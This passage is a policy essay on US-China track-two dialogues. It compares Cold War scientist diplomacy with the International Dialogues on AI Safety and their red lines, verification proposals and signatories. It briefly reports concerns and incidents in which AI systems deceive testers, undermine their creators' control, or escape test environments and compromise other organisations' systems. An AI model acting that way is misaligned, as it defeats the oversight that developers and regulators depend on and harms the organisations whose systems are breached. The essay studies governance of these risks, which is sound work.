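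China's conduct also suggests a simpler explanation, that it stopped testing once it had done the tests it needed. In 1963, Zhu had written a report for the Chinese premier calling that year's partial test ban "a big scam", because the superpowers had already done most of the tests they needed. From 1986, he and his colleagues expected Washington to push for a complete ban, and persuaded their government to speed up its testing before a ban came. They did so again in 1992. On 29 July 1996, hours after the last explosion in the series, China announced that it would stop testing. According to Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000* (2006), American intelligence records support this explanation.

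China therefore accepted the ban only after finishing the tests it most wanted, much as Zhu had accused the superpowers of doing. The first rush began two years before the dialogue, so the dialogue did not cause it. But talks of this kind could make such rushes easier by telling weapons scientists early what limits to expect. A government that expected a limit on training powerful AI systems might likewise train as much as possible first.

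Panofsky made a narrower claim, about peaceful nuclear explosions. China had wanted to keep the right to use them for purposes such as excavation. The Americans argued that such projects had failed in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and China eventually gave up the demand. Panofsky thought the argument had probably helped. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had resisted the argument, later changed his mind too, but said he did so because of pollution, not anything Panofsky had told him. Wang concludes that nobody can settle such questions while the Chinese archives remain closed.

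The dialogue's effect on expertise is easier to see. Before the 1991 meeting, Zhu expanded the staff working on arms control, and he helped establish arms-control physics as a field of study in China, with its own students. Wang thinks the talks prompted much of this. This growth gave the Chinese government experts who could work out what a treaty would require and who had a professional interest in arms control continuing.

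Later dialogues with China were less successful. The US Defense Department's threat-reduction agency spent about $5 million over fifteen years on unofficial nuclear talks, and stopped in 2019. Chinese participation had declined, and the Americans were frustrated that China would not agree to an official dialogue, according to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. In another case, the Union of Concerned Scientists reported that pessimistic views that Chinese experts expressed at a meeting in Shanghai reached senior officials, and very probably contributed to a decision to suspend official talks.

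### Centralised and open states

Evangelista argues that scientists' influence took different forms in Moscow and Washington because the Soviet state was centralised and the American one was open. In a centralised state, outsiders struggle to reach the few people who decide, but an idea that persuades those people becomes policy. The interview notes *Matthew Evangelista, 1994* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994) record this as his view of the Soviet Union before 1989. After that, Gorbachev lost control and faced more pressures, so persuading him achieved less. In an open state like the United States, scientists can easily get a hearing, but so can their opponents.

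The seismic project closely fits this pattern. Velikhov had access to Gorbachev, and the Soviet government overcame internal opposition within weeks. The American scientists won over the House of Representatives almost as quickly, but needed six more years to get a law ending tests. A centralised state can also reverse itself quickly, as the Soviet leadership did when it resumed testing.

Missile defence fits Evangelista's explanation less well, since Soviet policy took years to change even though the scientists had good connections. The leaders may not yet have been persuaded, but the explanation is then hard to test, because any delay could count as a failure of persuasion. A record of when Brezhnev changed his mind would make it more convincing.

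It is uncertain whether the explanation applies to China. Zhu's career suggests that a scientist with the right position could reach the top leaders, but he had to ask the military's permission just to hold a meeting. Evangelista himself asks whether Chinese scientists have privileged access to leaders today, and whether those leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment opposed it. He also points out that Soviet scientists were valuable partly because contact with the West was rare. Chinese and American scientists meet much more often, so a Chinese official has many other ways to learn what Americans think.

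### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

The American and Soviet governments owned every missile that the ABM Treaty covered, but in the United States, private companies build the most advanced AI systems and expect to make a great deal of money from them. A president who agreed to limit these systems would need laws or contracts to make the companies comply, and the companies could lobby against both. Guest and colleagues warn that scientists at a safety dialogue might accidentally reveal how to build more powerful systems, and that employers who fear this may not let their staff attend. But unlike a nuclear physicist, who could not change how the country handled its missiles without a treaty, a company scientist who is persuaded at a dialogue might change the company's practices without waiting for one.

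AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground far away, and a warhead gives off radiation. In 1989, Velikhov and the NRDC took scientists to a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea, where they detected a nuclear warhead by its gamma rays and neutrons. A large data centre is visible from space and uses a lot of electricity, but an outside observer cannot tell whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A finished model is a set of files that someone can copy to another building.

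Counting chips would help only up to a point, because better software allows the same chips to produce a more capable system. The scientists in Moscow in 1967 had a similar problem with missiles. Wiesner thought the only practical way to limit missiles was to count launchers, but new missiles could carry several warheads each, so two countries with equal numbers of launchers might have very unequal forces.

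Experts may not agree about verification either. In official technical talks in 1958, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain worked out how to police a nuclear test ban, but new data soon exposed loopholes in their scheme. Panofsky, who led the American side in further talks in 1959, noticed that whenever the delegations disagreed, the Soviets thought verification would be easier and the Americans thought it would be harder, as suited their governments. AI scientists who agree about red lines might divide in the same way over inspections.

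The pace of AI may be an even greater difficulty. The ABM Treaty came eight years after Soviet scientists first dismissed the idea, and China signed the test ban eight years after Panofsky's first meeting in Beijing. ChatGPT has existed for only half that time. Nuclear technology also changed during those talks, but when the physicists resumed their discussions in 1991, they were considering much the same weapons as in 1988. AI scientists who meet once a year have new systems to discuss each time, and a limit defined at one meeting may need redefining by the next.

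## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: meetings, signatories and texts

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety met five times between October 2023 and April 2026 and signed a public statement each time, whereas the American and Chinese weapons scientists who began meeting in 1988 issued no joint statements. The Dialogues' statements are a good record of what Chinese and Western experts will acknowledge together in public, and the lists of names give some idea of how close the signatories are to either government.

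### Founders and organisers

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang. Russell teaches at Berkeley and wrote the standard textbook on AI. Yao and Zhang are both at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhang is a former president of the internet company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park near Oxford, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from the research centre that Russell founded. (Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably through confusion with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which took place there two weeks later.)

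Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The forum started as a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and is now independent. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on its board in a personal capacity, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Some of the funding comes from the Packard Foundation, an American charity, whose *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

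The forum is a non-profit under American law, according to Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*. A Chinese official who suspects that AI safety is a pretext could cite that as evidence. The two founders from Tsinghua and the Chinese co-hosts weaken that argument. In Shanghai, the co-hosts were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads.

The forum also does research between meetings. Its topics include standards for reporting AI incidents, communication channels and procedures for joint investigations, according to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, a page for prospective research fellows.

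### How a meeting proceeds

The meetings last two to four days and begin with technical and policy sessions. In Beijing the experts described their research plans to each other and discussed how governments might regulate AI. In Venice the sessions covered early warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, verification and international governance, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the organisers' own record of the first four meetings. The experts then agree on a text and present it to officials or other policymakers. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined the scientists on the second day in Venice and signed the statement.

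The organisers do not record who writes the first draft. The Beijing statement contains detailed recommendations on registration, audits and market access, and two dozen people are unlikely to have written it from scratch in a day, so somebody probably brought a draft. Staff of the Safe AI Forum are the obvious candidates, since they attend the meetings and sign the statements. The participants would then have been amending a prepared text, as diplomats do, whereas Kelman's workshops had no such text.

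Participants do not have to sign the statements. More than 20 experts came to Ditchley Park, and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. It would be useful to know why the others did not, because objecting to a recommendation is very different from having an employer who would not allow a signature.

The officials who receive the statements are usually not named, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names two officials whom Geoffrey Hinton met around the time of the Shanghai meeting, and gives the official summaries of what was said. Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, and a few days later he met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. He told Long that AI must remain under human control, but the summaries don't show which particular dangers he raised.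 Neither meeting was part of the dialogue itself, but together they are stronger evidence that officials received the scientists' message than a reference to unnamed "senior officials".

### Ditchley Park and Beijing: what AI systems must not do

The Ditchley Park signatories warned that terrorists might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, that future systems might escape human control, and that even systems that worked as instructed could destabilise existing institutions. In the English text, they concluded that AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. The verb in the Chinese text is stronger and means that AI *will* pose such a risk.

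They addressed governments, especially those of the leading AI nations, and the companies that develop AI. They wanted governments to:

- register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies
- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents
- require independent audits of the most advanced developers.

They also asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety, and public funders to support safety research in at least the same proportion. The one-third figure in the Beijing statement therefore dates from October 2023, so a search for it in later official documents would start from that date.

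The Ditchley group wanted "red lines" too. If a system crossed one, its owners would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. But the group did not say what the lines were, and the Beijing meeting supplied them five months later. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

1. **Replication or improvement.** No system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes building new systems of similar or greater ability.
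2. **Power seeking.** No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
3. **Weapons.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out attacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
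5. **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Enforcing the other red lines depends on the one against deception. Regulators test whether a system can copy itself or help develop a weapon, and a clean result means little if the system can fool the testers.

The other definitions are loose. A company that lets an AI system design its successor does not break the rule as long as people approve and help, so the rule restrains the system much more than the company. "Unduly" has no agreed measure. The line on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a system carries out by itself, not those by criminals who use AI as a tool. The London meeting would be largely about such criminals.

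The red lines were vague, which made them easier to sign, but the enforcement proposals in Beijing were quite demanding. The signatories wanted countries to admit AI products to their markets only if an international audit found that the producer's home government had rules that met a global standard. If governments adopted this, an American or Chinese company could lose foreign customers because auditors had found its government's rules inadequate. Developers would also have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the red lines.

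### Venice: what governments should build

By September 2024, when it met in Venice, the group had turned its attention to institutions. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) took up a phrase from the Ditchley Park text, "global public good", but translated it differently. The earlier Chinese version had used something closer to "common interest of the world", while the Venice version used 全球公共产品, the economists' term for a good that benefits every country. Economists expect states to provide too little of such goods, because each would rather let the others pay.

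The signatories again warned of loss of control and malicious use, and mostly addressed states. They made three proposals. Under the one on emergency preparedness, each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would register models, report incidents and agree in advance on what to do in a crisis. The Venice group proposed this two years before Washington and Beijing agreed on their incident channel, although it had in mind a body for many countries rather than a bilateral channel.

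The scientists would define early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that show a model is approaching a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, the developer would have to submit a "safety case" before release, meaning a quantitative analysis that convinces the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training.

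The last proposal was for research on how a state could verify what a developer, or eventually another state, claimed about its AI systems. The methods might include audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Katzke and Futerman also put more trust in such checks than in public statements. The request was in one respect more modest than the one at Ditchley Park, because the group replaced the figure of one third with funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research.

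In Venice, the group also came closest to naming the rivalry between the two countries when it asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reports the call for cooperation but omits the reference to competition, as does the organisers' English summary. Separating cooperation from competition is fairly easy for basic research, which scientists can publish. It is harder for verification, because inspectors would need access to the systems the two countries are competing to build.

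### Shanghai: from prediction to evidence

The statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt mainly with deception and loss of control. The signatories called for safety evaluations and monitoring by developers, red lines that an international body could verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, observed that much of it echoed earlier statements from the dialogues.

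The signatories wrote that some existing systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", and they gave examples and case studies. Until then, the group had described loss of control as something that might happen later.

This should make the statement more useful to officials, because a minister has no good way to assess a prediction about superintelligence but can ask a national laboratory to repeat an experiment. Experts in the teaching role that Haas described can do more with one reproducible case of a system deceiving its testers than with another list of famous signatories.

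### London: a common threat from outside

At its April 2026 meeting at the Royal Society in London, co-hosted by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the group shifted its focus to what terrorists, criminals and lone individuals might do with AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the statement in both languages.

The signatories expected "non-state actors" with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They wrote that AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Biological misuse was developing more slowly. In two years, AI systems had gone from scoring well below experts with doctorates to outperforming them on tasks such as planning experiments and solving problems in the laboratory. The group warned that AI might soon help to design pathogens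 more dangerous than any in nature.

They recommended that states recognise a "common threat", and for the first time singled out the United States and China as having a particular responsibility to coordinate. Their requests were also more practical than before. They wanted governments to protect hospitals, power grids and other critical systems, and to learn how to do their own testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. They said companies that synthesise DNA should have to screen their orders. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access to a powerful new model, so that they can repair the flaws it finds before attackers can use it. They also wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of capability at which testing becomes compulsory and release may have to wait, and to write this into a "legal compact" instead of relying on voluntary promises.

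Loss of control was almost the only subject in Shanghai nine months earlier. In this text it appears near the end, as one of the "broader" risks for which the problems in cyberspace should serve as a warning.

The English and Chinese versions differ in ways that matter for comparisons with official documents. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", which each could do alone, while in the Chinese version they should commit to working together on prevention. In English, the group defined non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while in Chinese it defined them as actors without government authorisation. Governments sometimes hire private companies to hack foreign networks, and such a company could fall under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

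These differences may not be deliberate. The closing lines put the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese, which looks like a simple mistake. Tsinghua AIR calls the English text the original and the Chinese the official translation, but Chinese officials presumably read the Chinese.

### Whether an outside attacker makes agreement easier

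The emphasis of the five statements shifted from loss of control towards outside attackers suddenly, in London, rather than steadily over the series. The Ditchley Park and Venice statements gave weight to both. Only one of Beijing's red lines, the one on weapons, concerns help that AI might give to people, and the Shanghai meeting focused more on loss of control than any before it. The shift in London may have had less to do with diplomacy than with AI systems having become much better at hacking in the meantime.

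Still, the new subject has advantages for governments. Neither Washington nor Beijing has to admit that its own companies are building something they may be unable to control. Both already have police, health agencies and cybersecurity centres whose job is to stop criminals and epidemics. Officials who think rogue AI is science fiction can still worry about a gang shutting down a hospital.

Unlike restraint in the assurance game, protecting a power grid benefits a country whatever its rival does. An international agreement to do so therefore adds little, because a government would want to protect its grid anyway.

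The measures that do require cooperation also require trust. If American officials tell their Chinese counterparts about an unrepaired flaw in a common operating system, they help China defend itself but also show it a way into American networks. A government that delays a powerful model for testing loses time if the other does not. Delay would also affect the two countries unequally, because Chinese companies have relied heavily on releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The London group were especially concerned about these models because developers cannot recall them once released. Restricting the strongest models to approved users also raises the awkward question of who would approve a Chinese hospital that wanted to use an American model.

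An agreement about attackers is probably easier to reach, but mainly because its easiest parts require so little. It could still be a start on the harder problem of AI systems that misbehave on their own. A government laboratory that learns to test models for hacking ability can also test whether they deceive people, and a legal power to delay a release would help against either danger. But controls on users do nothing about a system that misbehaves before it has any users. In several incidents in 2026, AI models broke out of their developers' test environments and compromised other organisations' systems.

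### What the group left out

The Ditchley Park, Beijing, Venice and London texts contain nothing about American restrictions on chip exports to China, and neither does the organisers' summary of the Shanghai statement. The signatories blame no country. They have not discussed autonomous weapons or AI in the command of nuclear forces. In London they were concerned with attacks by criminals and terrorists, not with the two governments' hacking of each other.

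A few phrases come close to addressing these subjects. At Ditchley Park the group wanted governments to rein in "reckless competition" but did not say who was being reckless. In Beijing it called for measures to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading "while ensuring broad access to the benefits". An American official could read the call to stop the spread as a defence of export controls, while a Chinese official could read the call for broad access as a criticism of them.

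There are good reasons for the omissions. Computer scientists have no special knowledge of military balances, and a Chinese participant who signed a text accepting export controls would have a very hard time on returning home. If the group had insisted on dealing with chips, there might have been no statement. But governments would have to count chips to verify limits on training, so discussions of such limits will soon have to include them. Because of the omissions, the signatures are evidence of recognition of concern, but hardly of standing. The London group did name the United States and China together as leading AI powers with a shared responsibility, which is perhaps as far as scientists can go towards recognizing standing.

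The signatories have not asked for a general halt to AI development, although in Venice they wanted an international regime that would eventually prevent the most dangerous models. Someone who works for an AI company can therefore sign the statements without calling for the company to close.

### Who signed

The table counts the names on the organisers' lists. "Based in China" refers to where a person works. It also includes Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, although the organisers list no post for her.

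| Meeting | Signatories | Based in China |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | 4 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 11 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 |

Tsinghua AIR names the four founders among those present in London but does not list the signatories of the London statement. The omission matters because that statement contains the most direct request to Washington and Beijing, and its value as a signal depends on who signed it.

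Chinese participation grew quickly after the first meeting, and so did the number of participants with ties to the state. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, both signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Shanghai, two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) also signed: Wei Kai, the director of its AI institute, and Hu Naying. CAICT is linked to the state, and Concordia AI says it has an important role in evaluating AI safety, advising on policy and setting standards. It also collects safety commitments from Chinese AI companies, 22 of which had signed up by July 2025.

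These two signatories are probably the most useful on any of the lists for tracing how ideas moved into or out of the dialogues. CAICT had launched the company commitments in December 2024, seven months before its staff signed anything in Shanghai, so they may have contributed as many ideas to the meeting as they took from it.

Another possible route of influence is the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its creation a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. A Chinese planning official confirmed in July 2025 that the association had government support. Yao and Xue spoke at its first large public event that month.

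The Western signatories have less government experience, and it is less relevant to Washington. Sana Khareghani, who signed at Ditchley Park, used to run the British government's office for AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who signed in Venice, heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and was a justice of the California Supreme Court. The British officials whom Concordia AI mentioned presumably attended the Beijing meeting without signing, since none is among its 24 signatories. Judging by the posts listed, no serving American government official signed any of the texts, nor did any member of the American or Chinese armed forces. Singapore came closer to official participation than the United States or China. The head of its AI safety institute signed twice, and an executive of its media and technology agency signed in Venice.

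Chinese AI companies are also better represented among the signatories than Western ones. The Chinese signatories include Zhipu AI's chief executive and chief scientist, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of Stepfun. The only employee of a leading Western developer is Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, although another signatory, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advises Elon Musk's xAI. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The organisers have therefore had more chances to influence Chinese companies directly than American ones.

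Sceptics are also missing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and doubts that AI poses an existential risk, is on none of the four lists. Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield are on all of them. Agreement within this group is unsurprising. It shows that people with these views exist in both countries, but gives little indication of how many of their colleagues share them.

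### Other texts by some of the same people

Governments have sponsored related efforts, whose members overlap heavily with those of IDAIS. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Singapore's government did not want to wait a year for the next summit, so it held a scientific conference in April, Euronews (2025) reported. The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. Six of the eight scientists on its planning committee, including Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Xue, had signed at least one IDAIS statement by the end of July 2025.

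A second conference in May 2026 produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The conference's organisers wanted governments and companies to invest enough in safety research for it to keep pace with the technology. Research priorities are easier to agree on than red lines because no government has to give anything up.

The International AI Safety Report has the closest official connection. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominated members of its advisory panel, according to its 2026 announcement. The report surveys the evidence on what AI can do, which risks are emerging and how well safeguards work, and was meant to inform the governments meeting at India's 2026 AI summit. Officials can cite it as a scientific authority without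 endorsing anyone's list of demands.

This overlap makes the influence of IDAIS harder to isolate. If a Chinese ministry mentions the risk that AI will deceive its developers, the idea could have come from the Shanghai statement, the Singapore conference or Bengio's report, and Bengio was involved in all three.

In October 2026 a much larger group of scientists responded to the incidents in which AI models had escaped from their test environments. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), signed by 420 people, asked developers to keep models with hacking abilities disconnected from the internet at first. It also called for an international body to set standards for containing such models and to record every failure, with the records eventually made public. The signatories came from 34 countries and included Hinton and Bengio, according to Reuters' *Around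 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Haixin Duan of Tsinghua also signed.

The letter concerns the developers' own failures, a subject the London group had left out, and not what outsiders do with their products. It is also more critical. According to the letter, the incidents could be seen as evidence that AI needs better alignment, meaning that its behaviour should match what people intend, or as an irresponsible lapse in ordinary computer security. LeCun, who did not sign, takes roughly the second view, and Reuters reported that he attributed the incidents mainly to engineering failures. Since the letter's recommendations make sense on either reading, people who disagree about whether AI could ever escape human control were able to sign it. IDAIS has not so far tried to write a statement that both sides could sign, and its statements have had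 a few dozen signatories at most.

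## What participants and former officials report about AI dialogues

Concordia AI has counted about a dozen unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, including IDAIS. Most of the others publish little, so outsiders depend on what participants choose to tell reporters and audiences. The two that participants have described most fully deal with military uses of AI and involve former officials and retired officers much more than IDAIS does.

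### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019, a security conference in Beijing held a session on the risks of AI. Afterwards the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). The first round took place that October. Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, gave this account at a webinar with participants from both sides, transcribed in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

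By then the teams had held eleven rounds, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. Colin Kahl, who had been undersecretary of defence for policy under President Biden, led the American delegation. The Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the dialogue.

*The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), the Chinese team's interim report from CISS, lists 17 members. Two are retired senior colonels who used to work at the National Defense University. Only one, the head of a human-computer interaction laboratory, has an obviously technical post. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". IDAIS has far more computer scientists and names everyone who signs its statements.

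Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue for Brookings, said that the teams published nothing about it for the first few years. Before the early rounds, the two sides exchanged memos on how they understood various topics, and he thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. The memos gave participants an answer to people who wanted to rush AI weapons into service. Those people could argue that the other country did not understand the dangers and would take no precautions, so caution would only cause delay.

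This is how reassurance works in the assurance game, on a small scale. A memo is also better evidence of understanding than a signature, because only someone who understands how AI fails can write a good account of it. But the memos showed what Chinese experts knew, and the Chinese military might still ignore those experts.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the group about accidents with AI weapons and made sure nobody could tell which country was which. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The two delegations took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider found the differences informative because each side picked what it feared most.

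The teams also published a glossary in August 2024. According to CISS, the Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they had reached a joint interpretation of 25 by the time of the interim report. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher in the working group, said that when they discussed a term such as "meaningful human control", they wanted not only to agree on a definition but also to learn why the two countries understood it differently.

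### The series that met in Thailand

Another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the two governments' first official talks on AI in Geneva. This series of meetings, which began covering AI in about 2018, is more secretive than IDAIS. The two Americans who spoke to a DefenseScoop reporter beforehand asked for the article to appear only after the meeting, and one remained anonymous. *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* identifies the other as Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre.

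The American side was also much closer to its government than the Western members of IDAIS are. The team met Pentagon officials before leaving for Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous participant, a former senior official, said that people like him and Shanahan could also debrief old colleagues "over a beer".

According to a former official, the Chinese participants at first wanted to discuss broad principles rather than the cases the Americans preferred. In one exercise involving two fictional countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", a faulty algorithm caused one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The group realized that in a real crisis between the United States and China, nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could show how carefully it had tested the weapon. The participants therefore began drafting standards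 for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. The former official thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss details.

A China-US Focus commentary from outside the dialogues similarly predicted that the most productive talks on AI and military security would continue to be unofficial ones about practice.

Some of the conversation was much franker than any consensus statement. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that weapons should be 75 per cent safe. The Americans asked whether he would really accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident. He replied by asking what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The former official was not sure whether this was a joke. If the Chinese official was serving at the time, the meeting was, strictly speaking, track one-and-a-half.

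The former official also assumed that someone at each meeting was there to collect information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster. If he was right, intelligence reports are a route of transfer that Kelman's theory did not include and that historians will find very hard to document.

### Channels for companies and economic policy

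OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere took part in undisclosed talks with people from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions in July and October 2023, according to DailyAI's summary of a Financial Times report. The large Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent. By contrast, Chinese companies are better represented than Western ones among the signatories of the IDAIS statements. Companies may find it easier to send staff to undisclosed meetings because they don't have to defend their staff's signatures on a statement.

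Other dialogues mix AI with economic questions. In October 2025, former officials, academics and people from industry met in Beijing for four days of off-the-record talks, the eighth round of a series on the digital economy. They then published an agreed text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), with the names of both delegations. Their agenda included semiconductors, which the IDAIS statements avoid. This suggests that a joint text can address semiconductors if the participants know something about trade.

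MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes a channel that openly includes officials. Representatives of Chinese government agencies and local authorities met Americans from the Asia Society and elsewhere in Beijing that August. The topics included AI, trade and political trust.

### Mutual interest without mutual trust

After seven years of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, David Edelman, one of its American members, said it took place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He was talking to Ryan Hass, another member, in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said the two governments don't trust each other, but neither wants an accidental war or terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

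Xiao and Meserole, however, both reported that trust had grown among the participating experts, which Meserole credited partly to dinners and private conversations. Edelman was describing trust between the governments. These accounts are believable, but together they are rather discouraging, because seven years of good relations among influential people had not made the governments trust each other. Relations might have been worse without the dialogue.

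Xiao thought the dialogue had achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding. She admitted that political tension had limited its progress and that new sanctions made the meetings harder. Hass said some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then a later one would suddenly move forward.

Participants still disagreed on some points. In early 2025, Hass observed that his Chinese colleagues were more doubtful than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, would arrive soon or at all. Dong attributed this partly to a Chinese philosophical tradition which holds that people learn from experience but never reach complete knowledge, and partly to Chinese companies' focus on practical products.

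By September 2026 the gap seemed narrower. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, a translation of an article for Foreign Policy, wrote that the two countries were beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety. She noted that the heads of leading laboratories in both countries, including DeepSeek's chief executive, had been speaking publicly about AGI. Better AI systems probably did more to narrow the gap than any dialogue, since the participants had already been meeting for five years when Hass noticed the disagreement.

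The dispute over standing also continued. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, a member of the Chinese team, said that China probably hoped the United States would distinguish governing AI from containing China's technology, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

### Kimmel's poll

In a small poll that Kimmel published in September 2026, people who had negotiated officially with China were less hopeful than people who attend unofficial dialogues. He asked both groups to rate twelve possible topics for official American-Chinese talks on AI safety. The first group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. The second was six people who worked on track-two dialogues or AI safety.

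They scored each topic from 1 to 5 on feasibility and on value. Feasibility was the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress on the topic, given all the ways such talks fail. Value was the topic's importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Siddiqui and colleagues, and others from news coverage of the planned talks.

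Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility. These were nuclear risk, on which the two governments had already reached an agreement under Biden, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The track-two group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent.

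Four topics did best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI models will help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

The first three resemble the subject of the IDAIS statement signed in London five months earlier. Kimmel's explanation is that experts can discuss these threats technically and that the two governments' interests mostly coincide.

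The poll has serious limits. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 5 raises the average by more than 0.4, which could easily move a topic across the 50 per cent line. All the former officials were Kimmel's professional contacts, and he found the other group through his contacts and their referrals. He is a former diplomat, so he may know more people who share his caution. The poll included no Chinese officials, although the feasibility of any topic depends on them as much as on the Americans.

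Still, the difference between the groups is believable, because people choose their work partly by what they expect from it. Someone who thought dialogue with China hopeless would be unlikely to spend years on track two. Kimmel's poll cannot show which group is right, and the former officials have their own bias. Many of them watched negotiations fail, so they may underestimate how far a new danger could change what governments will accept.

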